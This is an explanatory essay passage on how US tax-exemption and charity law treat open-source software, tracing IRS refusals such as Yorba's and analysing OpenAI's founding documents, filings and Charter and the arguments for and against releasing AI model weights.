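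According to Williamson, three or four agents then reviewed every application related to open-source software. The IRS asked applicants about commercial uses of their programs and whether they would change their licences to forbid for-profit use. Software under such a licence would not be open source in the usual sense. The average wait for a decision grew from about nine months to perhaps two or three years. The Open Source Digital Voting Foundation, now the OSET Institute, waited seven years and spent more than $100,000 on legal fees before the IRS approved it.

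In 2013 the public learned that the same list included conservative "tea party" groups. A Treasury investigation found that the IRS had used inappropriate criteria. The IRS abolished the list and moved the second stage of review to its chief counsel's office.

Williamson sided with the applicants but conceded that some of the scrutiny was fair, because certain software companies had tried to run their development work as a public charity while a related company sold commercial services. He hoped the worst of the scrutiny was over, but warned that the IRS was still unlikely to treat free software as charitable in itself.

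### The refusal of the Yorba Foundation

The best-known refusal from this period concerns the Yorba Foundation, a small San Francisco nonprofit. Yorba wrote free tools for organising photos and editing audio and video on GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. It applied for 501(c)(3) status in December 2009, and the IRS (2014) sent it a proposed refusal almost four and a half years later, on 22 May 2014.

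The IRS's *Determination Letter 201505040* (2015) concerns the same case. The agency deleted Yorba's name before releasing the letter, but the date, the facts and the wording match. Yorba did not protest, so the refusal became final in November 2014.

Writing software made up 90 per cent of Yorba's activities. Yorba published the code under a licence that let anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. The IRS objected mainly to that permission. Because people could use the tools for business, for fun or in an election campaign, the agency concluded that Yorba had a substantial non-exempt purpose.

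Yorba had argued that it qualified on several grounds, and the IRS rejected each of them:

- **Helping the poor.** Yorba offered an alternative to programs that could cost $1,000. The IRS replied that it didn't know who its users were, or whether any of them were poor. The general public was not a "charitable class", meaning an open-ended group of people who share a characteristic such as poverty.
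- **Promoting the arts.** The IRS compared the tools to paint and brushes, which an artist may use but which do not themselves promote art.
- **Building a public work.** Public works are facilities such as roads and parks that governments ordinarily provide. The IRS held that software is not one, and that outside contributors still owned much of Yorba's code.
- **Education.** Yorba said that people learned by studying its code. The IRS called that learning incidental, because Yorba offered very little actual instruction.
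- **Scientific research.** The IRS found that Yorba was making finished products, and that its testing only fixed programming errors.

The IRS also said that even if Yorba had done some research, releasing the code was like releasing a commercial product, "not like the publication of scientific research". By that reasoning, a laboratory that put a model's weights online without a paper might not have published its research. The agency's position is debatable, because the regulation counts copyrights, processes and formulae among the results of research, and source code can contain all of them. Still, a laboratory that wants to meet the publication test would be safer publishing a paper as well as the weights.

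The argument about "any purpose" is harder to defend. Companies use public libraries and roads, and nobody thinks this makes either a commercial project. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the decision rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of open source software". The IRS has a better point about evidence. A charity that claims to help poor people should be able to show that it reaches some of them, but Yorba could only count downloads.

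The requirement to serve a charitable class can even discourage release. A developer that supplies its software only to free clinics can easily say whom it serves. Putting the same software online for everyone may help many more clinics, but it gives the IRS a reason to say that the developer no longer serves a charitable class.

### Later refusals

The IRS abolished its watch list but continued to apply the same reasoning. *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), a separate case from Yorba's, concerns an applicant that offered a web-based tool for managing research projects. Most users paid nothing, but professional users could pay a yearly subscription for more storage, better support and the records that clinical trials need. The applicant also prepared science lessons for schools.

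The IRS found that the founding documents were too broad, because making research accessible through affordable tools is not in itself an exempt purpose. It classed the software work as routine product development because the applicant tested no hypotheses and published no findings of its own. Users, who might include drug companies, owned the results of their research and could keep them private. The applicant then offered to spend more time on schools, but the IRS refused the exemption because the software remained a substantial commercial activity.

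This applicant gave away access to a running program, and the IRS did not describe the code as open source. Yorba gave away the code itself, but neither kind of release persuaded the agency.

Limiting free use to good causes doesn't guarantee tax exemption. The developer in the IRS letter of 2019 had made software that used artificial intelligence to group comments in public discussions by topic. It planned to offer the software free to charities and government agencies, and to sell a customisable version to commercial users. The IRS held that providing free services to charities is not automatically charitable. It also objected that the developer would give free training to outside firms, which would then earn money from installing and supporting the commercial version.

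The developer's articles stated that its purpose was to promote the development and adoption of its own products and public access to them. The IRS found this purpose broader than section 501(c)(3) allows. A nonprofit whose articles list little besides public access to a technology may therefore find the exemption harder to get.

Several recent applicants looked more sympathetic. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202550032* (2025) refused tax exemption to an organisation whose free software helped people get around internet censorship. The organisation also studied new methods of censorship, but the IRS objected that a substantial part of its work was writing software that anyone in the world could use. The applicant in the IRS's *Determination Letter 202530014* (2025) intended its software primarily for schools, nonprofits and public bodies, as Stradley Ronon explain, but would have let anyone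 else use it too. It also planned to pay its founder's company, which was a second defect in the application.

GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026) reproduces another refusal, which the IRS released that February. The applicant wrote free add-ons for mobile apps, and the agency again objected to software "for anyone to use for any purpose".

Bloomberg Tax's *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025) argues that the IRS should recognise open-source software as charitable when it serves an educational or civic purpose or acts as public infrastructure. Congress or the IRS could adopt such a rule. It would make it easier for a nonprofit that releases its software to get an exemption, but it would not require any other nonprofit to release anything.

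### Open-source bodies that do hold the exemption

Many open-source organisations have 501(c)(3) status, including the Free Software Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Open Source Initiative. Timing explains part of the difference between these organisations and Yorba. The IRS approved the Free Software Foundation and Apache before 2010, although both produce general-purpose software that companies use heavily. If either applied today with the same description of its work, it might well get a denial letter like Yorba's.

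Williamson found that between 2010 and 2014 the IRS tended to approve 501(c)(3) applications for software with a recognisably charitable or educational use. Examples include OpenMRS, which makes a medical records system for health workers, particularly in developing countries; the Sahana Software Foundation, whose programs support disaster relief; and the Apereo Foundation, whose programs are for educational institutions. The IRS tended to refuse applications for general tools, such as BigBlueButton's web conferencing software and OpenFOAM's programs for modelling fluid flow.

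The line between the groups the IRS approved and those it refused was not very clear. Apereo supported a calendar system that a business could use as easily as BigBlueButton's conferencing software. The IRS approved three charities that worked on secure, private communication, even though it refused LEAP. One of the three, Brave New Software, made tools to get around censorship, similar to those of the applicant the IRS turned down in 2025.

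The IRS first refused Brave New Software's application, then reversed itself after a protest. It did the same for the OpenStack Foundation, a trade association. Yorba and the applicants of 2019 and 2021 let the deadline for protesting pass, so their refusals became final and they could no longer seek a court ruling. The published refusals give a somewhat one-sided picture of the law because they set out at length IRS arguments that no judge has tested. Protesting is probably worthwhile for an applicant with a good case.

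Working in a charitable field does not qualify an organisation for exemption if insiders may profit. In *Determination Letter 201814010* (2018), the IRS refused to reinstate the exemption of an organisation that supported free medical-record software, the same field as OpenMRS. The organisation's website directed doctors to companies that sold installation and maintenance, and some of those companies had ties to its board members.

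OpenAI applied in 2016, after the IRS had abolished its watch list, and received its exemption about two months later. The IRS does not give detailed reasons when it approves an application, but OpenAI had promised regular research publications as well as open-source software, whereas Yorba had only software. An AI nonprofit that releases its models has a stronger case for exemption if it presents them as part of a research or teaching programme than if distributing software is its main activity.

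An open-source project could also be organised as a trade association, which is exempt under section 501(c)(6) and is included in the table for comparison. A trade association must promote the shared interests of a line of business. In 2025 the IRS refused this exemption to a blockchain project because its software could benefit too many different kinds of business, according to Stradley Ronon.

| Ground for exemption | Must the organisation release its technology? | Is free release enough for exemption? | Are gifts deductible? |
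|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific, 501(c)(3) | Only some research results, and only if it relies on publication to qualify | No; the work must be scientific research, not product development | Usually |
| Charitable, 501(c)(3) | No | No; the work must meet a charitable need, and the IRS looks for a charitable class | Usually |
| Educational, 501(c)(3) | No | No; the organisation must instruct people | Usually |
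| Social welfare, 501(c)(4) | No | No; the work must benefit a community and not resemble an ordinary business | Generally not |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | No | No; the work must promote a line of business | Not as charitable gifts |

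## Reading the founding documents: what OpenAI promised and how the wording changed

OpenAI's founders and managers wrote about openness in a certificate of incorporation, a tax application, annual returns, a charter and a blog post. Only the certificate directly limits what the nonprofit's directors may do. The certificate's commitment to openness was loosely worded from the start, and OpenAI replaced it with a looser one in April 2020.

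### Why a purpose clause binds directors more firmly than a blog post

A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation, and the directors have no authority to act outside it. Lawyers call doing so *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers. This rarely matters to an ordinary business, whose certificate usually allows any lawful activity, but a charity's certificate commits it to particular purposes. Not for Private Gain (2025) relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which Delaware's supreme court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A deal that clearly threatens the charitable purpose does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors have approved it.

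Public officials can also enforce the certificate. The California Department of Justice (2025) lists compliance with articles of incorporation among its attorney general's responsibilities, but no official is responsible for enforcing a charity's blog posts. OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 announcement post that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The board could have dropped that policy at its next meeting without filing anything. The post can still serve as evidence, for example of what a donor had read before giving money.

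A purpose clause can be changed, however. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a majority of the board of a nonstock corporation can ordinarily amend the certificate by passing a resolution and filing the new text with the state. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 give the corporation's members a vote on any amendment but make the directors the only members, while the certificate says the corporation has no members. Either way, a board of no more than seven people could rewrite the purpose without asking donors, staff or the public. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of the largest donors, left the board in February 2018 and so had no vote on the 2020 amendment.

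The board now has a little less freedom. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general did not object to the 2025 restructuring, but OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant governance changes. Those would presumably include a new purpose clause.

### The 2015 clause, phrase by phrase

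Under the third article of the 2015 certificate, the corporation's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The article adds that the resulting technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

Courts interpret a certificate much as they interpret a contract. Delaware judges apply the plain meaning of the words and look at outside evidence only if they are ambiguous, according to Not for Private Gain, while California judges are more willing to consider such evidence. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so the Delaware approach would probably apply.

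The founders wrote that the technology *will* benefit the public, but that the corporation will only *seek to* open-source it. The difference suggests that directors have a duty to try to open-source the technology, which they can fulfil while keeping a particular model private, as long as they have honestly considered releasing it.

The wording is also vague about what they had to try to release. "Technology" has no "all" or "its" in front of it, so a board that released some useful software and kept the rest could say that it had open-sourced technology. It is unclear whether the founders had a model's weights in mind, since in 2015 "open source" usually meant code.

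"For the public benefit" could be either the reason for releasing technology or a limit on when to release it. If it is a limit, the board need not release a model that would do the public more harm than good. This reading fits a refusal on safety grounds well but a refusal on commercial grounds less well, because the public then benefits only indirectly, through whatever the nonprofit later does with the money.

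"When applicable" is the loosest phrase and the hardest to interpret. People normally call a rule "applicable" when it covers a case, but the founders may have meant "appropriate". They did not specify who decides, so the decision is left to the board. A court would probably ask whether the directors had decided in good faith, not whether the judge would have made the same choice.

The clause still requires something. If the board resolved never to open-source anything, the corporation would no longer be seeking to do so, and "when applicable" can hardly mean "never". A board that went for years without discussing the question would be in a similar position. An attorney general investigating either case would want to see the board's minutes. OpenAI has never refused completely. It published Gym in 2016 and the weights of two models in 2025, so a complaint under the old clause would have to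 be about particular models.

The most awkward facts for OpenAI date from July 2019, when the original wording was still in force. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, describes an agreement between Microsoft, the nonprofit and the company. It gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. The nonprofit had thus promised a business partner not to do something that its own certificate committed it to seek. OpenAI could answer that Microsoft was investing $1 billion at the same time, and that a year's delay on one model was a minor sacrifice for the research the money would fund. The clause is loose enough that this answer is probably sufficient. It would be much weaker if OpenAI had promised to keep every model closed permanently.

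There is also some doubt about whether the sentence on open source is part of the purpose. OpenAI could argue that its purpose was to fund AI work and that the next sentence only described how it expected to proceed. But both sentences are in the article that the rest of the certificate refers to for the corporation's purposes. In the background section of her ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated open-sourcing technology as one of the core principles on which the founders built OpenAI, though she was not deciding what the clause required.

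### From "open source" to "distribute"

OpenAI filed an amended certificate on 23 April 2020. OpenAI (2025) quotes both versions in its motion asking the court to decide Musk's case without a trial. The new specific purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The sentence about releasing the technology keeps its structure, but the corporation now "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable".

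Unlike open-source licensing, distribution need not give people any right to change or pass on what they receive, and a company can distribute a product by selling it. Someone seeking to hold OpenAI to more could argue that distributing something means handing over copies, as it does in copyright law, and that a customer who sends requests to OpenAI's computers never receives a copy of the model. A court might well find this argument too technical, because the certificate is not a copyright licence and people commonly speak of distributing a service.

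The new wording is broader in one respect, because "it" refers to the resulting technology as a whole, while the old sentence mentioned only "technology". The new clause might therefore make it harder for OpenAI to justify keeping a model entirely for its own use, but the board could still satisfy the clause by selling access.

The timing suggests that OpenAI amended the certificate to match its business. In June 2020, about seven weeks after the amendment, it began offering paid access to its models. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 describes the service as a private test for select, approved developers. OpenAI also reviewed each app before launch. This was a form of distribution, but it was not open source.

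Anyone who wants to rely on the current wording should order a copy of the certificate from Delaware. The nonprofit changed its name in October 2025, which requires another amendment to the certificate, and the board may have changed other parts of it at the same time.

### Whether earlier gifts remain subject to the old wording

About $130.5 million of the donations, or 98 per cent, came in before the amendment, while the certificate still referred to open source. OpenAI's motion puts its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, and its return for 2020 shows $2.7 million received that year.

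Charity law usually requires a charity to use a gift for the purposes for which it received it. In 1977 a California appeals court held that a corporation founded to run the Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles could not lease out the hospital and spend the rent on clinics. Clinics are charitable too, but the corporation's articles committed it to running a hospital. By the same reasoning, the board could change OpenAI's purpose for future gifts but not for money OpenAI already had.

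OpenAI's 2015 certificate supports this less than it seems to. It makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE", but that sentence closely follows California's sample articles for new charities, so it is weak evidence that the founders wanted to fix the words about open source for ever. If OpenAI dissolves, the same article also allows its remaining assets to go to any tax-exempt charitable, educational or religious body, including one with no interest in software, such as a food bank.

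OpenAI also argues that its donors attached no conditions. Its motion cites the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law, under which a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust in the Restatement's sense. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations with donor restrictions. On this view, donors gave to a corporation whose board could lawfully amend its certificate, and they accepted the risk that it would.

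Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that this settled the matter. She noted that a gift to a university for medical research can create a trust even if the university already does medical research, and she found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had given on condition that OpenAI stay open source. Musk later lost the case, but the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the case's core question as still unanswered.

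An unrestricted gift probably remains subject to the purposes in force when the charity received it. But this would do little to help someone who wants OpenAI to release a current model. The old clause committed OpenAI only to try to open-source some technology when applicable, and it would apply to what the early donations paid for, such as the software that learned to play the video game Dota 2. To reach a recent model, a claimant would also have to trace charitable property into a company that has spent far larger sums of investors' money.

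### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

The application for tax exemption was more definite about openness than the certificate, because it promised regular publication and open-source licences without a qualifier like the certificate's "when applicable". According to the Associated Press report on ABC News, OpenAI called regular sharing with the public "central to the mission" and intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis".

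OpenAI was more careful about commercial matters. It wrote only that it "does not plan" to develop commercial products and "intends to retain" its intellectual property, and that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. These statements described its intentions in 2016, so a later change of mind does not make them false. Its research plans, modest by today's standards, were to build software that could solve a wide variety of games, a robot that could do housework, and a system that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language.

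OpenAI made these statements in its application to obtain a ruling from the IRS. They are not a contract with the public, and only the IRS can act on them directly. The agency's approval letter indicated that no addendum applied, so it attached no special condition about publishing. An organisation that departs from its application loses the protection of the ruling, because Treasury regulations let it rely on the ruling only while its character, purposes and methods of operation stay substantially the same.

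### Applying the publication test to OpenAI

OpenAI may not have had to meet the publication test. The 2015 certificate mentions only "charitable and/or educational purposes", and the IRS's letter recognises an exemption under section 501(c)(3) without naming the purpose on which it rests. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was exempt as a charity and that the rules for scientific organisations did not apply.

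The application makes that hard to believe, because it described a research organisation and its phrase about making research available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis" comes almost word for word from the regulation on scientific research. OpenAI's lawyers, a San Francisco firm that specialises in nonprofits, would have known this. Calling the research charitable would probably not have exempted it from the rules on scientific research.

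OpenAI's plans for 2016 easily pass the test, because making the results available to everyone is the first of the three ways research can count as public. OpenAI also planned to retain intellectual property, which brought in the separate rule on patents, copyrights, processes and formulae that an organisation keeps. Open-source licences would have met that rule, at least for software, so they were more important than they may have seemed.

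OpenAI moved away from these plans in stages, so the result of the test depends on the model. With GPT-3, in 2020, it published a long paper on the design, training data and results but did not release the weights. That is close to the invented case of Northlake, which had the better argument on publication but a real problem with the rule on retained formulae. With GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI also withheld the details of the design and training, and a report without those details would almost certainly fail the requirement of adequate publication.

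By then, though, the nonprofit was doing very little research itself. It had 113 employees in 2018 and 11 in 2020. According to the January 2026 ruling, substantially all the intellectual property it had developed had gone to the company along with the staff. Grants were its largest expense in 2020, at about $10.3 million of the $13 million it spent.

The nonprofit nevertheless listed GPT-3 among its research accomplishments in its 2020 return, explaining that it had achieved them through its control of the company. It would be awkward for OpenAI to count a model as charitable work on its return and then deny that the charity's publication rules applied to that model. Even if the IRS found that the research failed the test, it could not order OpenAI to publish GPT-4.

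### What an exempt organisation must report when its plans change

A tax-exempt organisation does not need the IRS's permission to change its plans, but it must report significant changes on its annual return, Form 990. It must state whether it has started any significant new programme, stopped one or significantly changed how it carries one out, and whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since it filed its previous return. If it answers yes to either question, it must explain the change on an attachment, Schedule O.

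A nonprofit that told the IRS it would publish everything and later decides to sell access instead should therefore describe the new programme and report any amendment to its certificate. Doing so does not oblige it to return to the original plan.

These answers are easy to misread. OpenAI answered no to the question about governing documents on its 2020 return, although it had amended its certificate in April 2020. This does not prove that it failed to report the change, because the question covers the period since the previous filing, and OpenAI did not sign the 2020 return until November 2021. If it filed its 2019 return after April 2020, a reader would need to check that return for the amendment.

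The return for 2018 has a similar discrepancy. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the filing on a data site, shows eight voting directors, although the 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven. OpenAI again answered no to the question about changes to its governing documents, and its *Schedule O* for that year describes no such change. The members may have amended the bylaws in 2017, in which case an earlier return should mention it.

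### How the mission statement changed on the tax returns

Form 990 also asks for a short description of the organisation's mission. Simon Willison, a software developer, copied out and compared OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. The table follows *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026).

| Return for | Openness and distribution | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | "We want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way"; benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | Help the world build safe AI technology |
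| 2018 to 2020 | No sentence about sharing openly; wide and even distribution of benefits remains | Unchanged |
| 2021 | Wide and even distribution of benefits remains | OpenAI itself will develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology |
| 2022 and 2023 | Unchanged | Adds AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Only that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None |

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) leaves unclear when the sentence about openness disappeared, because it prints the sentence under 2018 and 2019 but after the closing quotation mark. The mission statement at the front of the 2018 return does not include the sentence.

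OpenAI did not sign its 2018 tax return, which omits the sentence, until 15 November 2019, so it would be misleading to say that it dropped the sentence in 2018. By the time it signed, it had been running a for-profit company for eight months and had signed its agreement with Microsoft. As recently as August 2017, it had stated in its registration with California that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI removed "open source" from its certificate about five months after it signed the return.

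OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology" from the beginning but added the word "safely" only in its return for 2022. "Safely" was still there in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. Gioino is therefore mistaken in writing that it appeared in every filing before the one for 2024. The 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, contains neither "safe" nor "safely". It also omits the aim of distributing AI's benefits widely and evenly, which is a greater loss for anyone arguing that OpenAI should release its technology.

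Willison writes that the mission statement on a nonprofit's tax return has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether the organisation is keeping to its mission. This is partly true, since an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury and a charity would have to explain activities that contradicted its stated mission. But the statement describes the organisation rather than governing it. OpenAI could not have escaped the open-source clause by leaving openness out of a return, and restoring the old sentence now would not give anyone a right to its models.

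### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI committed itself in the Charter to providing public goods, which at the time included "publishing most of our AI research". It warned in the same sentence that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

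The warning helps OpenAI against anyone who says it gave up openness without notice, because it came almost a year before the for-profit company and two years before the amended certificate. It also shows that, while the phrase "when applicable" still referred to open source, OpenAI understood it to mean that publishing was the normal practice and safety could justify an exception.

The Charter warns that OpenAI will publish less, but it does not mention competitors or revenue as reasons. The warning therefore covers keeping a model secret because criminals might misuse it, but not to protect sales. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4, so the Charter justifies only part of that decision.

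OpenAI does not appear to have treated the Charter as a governing document. In its 2018 return, it listed the Charter among the year's accomplishments but answered no when asked whether its governing documents had changed. The Charter gained some contractual force in 2019, when OpenAI announced that all investors and employees of the new company would sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stakes. Those agreements stop investors from complaining that the company put the Charter before profit, but they don't give the public a right to demand research papers. OpenAI had already predicted in the Charter that it would publish fewer of them.

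### The documents in order of legal force

The documents below are listed in order of how much each limits what the nonprofit may do. A lower document cannot override a higher one, but it can help to interpret it. For example, if a court found the open-source clause ambiguous, the tax application might help to clarify it.

| Document | What it contains about release | Legal force | How OpenAI can change it |
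|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | 2015: seek to open-source technology when applicable. 2020: seek to distribute it when applicable | Binds the directors; attorneys general can enforce it | Board vote and a filing in Delaware; earlier gifts may remain subject to the old purposes |
| Bylaws, 2016 | Nothing | Bind the directors on procedure | Vote of the members, who are the directors |
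| Application for tax exemption, 2016 | Research freely available; software under open-source licences | The IRS relied on it in granting the exemption; a substantial departure can end the protection of the ruling | OpenAI reports new plans on later returns |
| California registration, 2017 | Wants to share its plans and capabilities openly | Signed under penalty of perjury; mainly evidence of intentions at the time | Later filings can describe new plans |
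| Mission statements on Form 990 | Sharing openly, in the returns for 2016 and 2017 only | Signed under penalty of perjury; mainly evidence of how OpenAI described itself | New wording in the next return |
| Charter, 2018 | Publishing most research, with a warning of less to come | A public policy, with some contractual force inside the company from 2019 | A new policy, subject to any agreements that refer to the Charter |
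| Founding blog post, 2015 | Encouragement to publish; patents shared with the world | None by itself; evidence of what donors and staff read | A new post, or none |

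## Judging whether a mission to benefit humanity requires release

Since April 2020, the specific purpose in the nonprofit's certificate has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Some critics of OpenAI argue directly from that purpose, without relying on the looser sentence about distribution:

1. OpenAI must work for the benefit of humanity.
2. Humanity benefits most if anyone can use, study and change the technology.
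3. OpenAI must therefore release its technology openly.

The first premise is sound for the nonprofit, because its purpose clause binds its directors. The second is a prediction about what happens after a release, and it could be true of some models but not others. Even if both are true, the conclusion also requires that a charity must always choose the means that does the most good, and US law has no such rule. For example, a charity that exists to relieve hunger can hand out meals or teach people to farm, and no court will make it switch from meals to farming lessons because the lessons would feed more people per dollar.

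### What directors owe the mission

The law mostly leaves the choice of means to the directors, but they have duties when they make it.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and think before they decide. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. A challenger who complains only of carelessness has to prove gross negligence. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's supreme court applied the standards of corporate law, rather than the stricter ones for trustees, to the directors of a charitable corporation. If a board read the safety tests, heard from people who favoured release and then voted to keep a model's weights private, it would almost certainly be safe from a duty-of-care claim, even if the decision turned out badly. The same rule would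 protect a board that voted to publish the weights after a similar process.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. Suppose three of a charity's five directors own shares in a company that sells access to the charity's model, and those three vote to keep the weights private. They gain from the secrecy, so the presumption no longer protects them. They would have to show that the decision was fair to the charity, and a judge would examine the reasons for secrecy much more closely. But the judge would be more likely to set the vote aside, or make the directors repay what they gained, than to order the charity to publish the weights.

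Lawyers disagree about whether directors also have a duty of obedience to the charity's purpose. In 1999 a New York court relied on that duty when it refused to let the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital sell its buildings and spend the money on clinics. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, expects directors to keep to the purpose as part of their other duties, and its restatement on charities does not recognise a separate duty of obedience.

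The dispute probably matters little for release. On either view, directors may not abandon the charity's purpose but can usually choose how to pursue it. The result changes if the founding documents make openness part of the purpose. A nonprofit whose certificate required it to publish every model it trained could not keep one secret because its directors thought secrecy was better for humanity. OpenAI's certificate has never been that definite.

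Directors of a nonprofit with a broad mission must therefore consider release honestly, but they seldom have to choose it. Their legal position would be weakest if they had never considered the question, or if nobody could reasonably believe that their choice served the mission. The best arguments for and against release help in judging whether OpenAI's choices are reasonable.

### The case for open release

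People can use an open model without anyone's permission, and nobody can take it away from them or raise the price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports this case with examples of needs that a company selling access might never bother to meet. In East Africa, cassava growers can diagnose a sick plant with a phone's camera, even without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Businesses want the same independence. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of its Ergo model partly because customers wanted to run it on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

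In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. However, open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, and developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure. Some of the best open models are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters, so very few people could run it at home. Most would have to rent access from a company that hosts it, though they could choose between hosts.

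Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can test a model freely and examine its inner workings, and the developer can't cut them off if it dislikes the results. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that people who serve vulnerable communities won't use a system they don't trust and want to know what data went into it. This is an argument for releasing more than companies usually do. Fortune noted that most companies that publish weights do not fully disclose their training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

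The argument for release closest to OpenAI's origins is that if a few companies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them and on what terms. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's lead in AI. But it is now harder to argue that any one laboratory must release its models to prevent a monopoly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open models with the best ones that companies offered to the public. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. The public can therefore download something close to the best models on sale. That depends on companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish weights, and none has promised to do so forever.

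### The case for withholding

A company that sells access to a model can block a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. It cannot do this for published weights, because people who have downloaded them keep their copies and can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it gave this reason in a passage that VentureBeat quoted, calling paid access "inherently safer" because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses.

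There is much better evidence of the danger now than in 2020, when it was mostly a guess. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards before release. Publishing the weights would let anyone remove those safeguards, so a board would have good reason to refuse.

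Even a developer committed to open weights may limit what it releases. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This is a sensible compromise, though someone with enough computing power might be able to train the skill back in.

The main weakness of the case for withholding a model is that it works only until somebody else publishes an equally capable one, which may take a few months on Raschka's figures. That delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the new model can find. It is much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix so quickly. A board should compare the harm from publishing a model with the harm people could already do with models they can download.

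### Sutskever's email of January 2016

Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its first research director, argued for withholding technology. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk, copying in two other co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in response to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase suddenly. He reasoned that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one first.

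Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in response to Musk's lawsuit, to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. Its quotation ends with an ellipsis, but the copy that Internal Tech Emails reproduces from the court exhibits includes the rest of the sentence. There, Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". So in 2016 he favored openness for a while because it would attract researchers, but thought OpenAI should give it up when the technology became dangerous.

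The exchange is good evidence that at least two founders did not equate benefiting humanity with publishing everything. It is weaker evidence about the certificate, which OpenAI had filed the previous month with a commitment to seek to open-source technology. A private email can't amend a certificate, and the public did not know about this one. The reply "Yup" also may not have meant agreement with every point in the message.

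The founders had already thought about who should decide. In a November 2015 email, also published by OpenAI (2024), Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Researchers would presumably have been free to release everything else. The bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016 do not contain the rule.

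### What OpenAI has released since 2019

OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. It published a much smaller version, about 8 per cent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. In May it announced a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, while selected research institutions studied possible misuses.

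That November OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the code and weights. It hoped this would help people detect text written by GPT-2, which is a safety reason for release. It later described the episode to a US government agency as an experiment, and said it had gained the confidence to publish after seeing no significant misuse. As an experiment it went well, although the lack of significant misuse may also mean that the model was never very dangerous.

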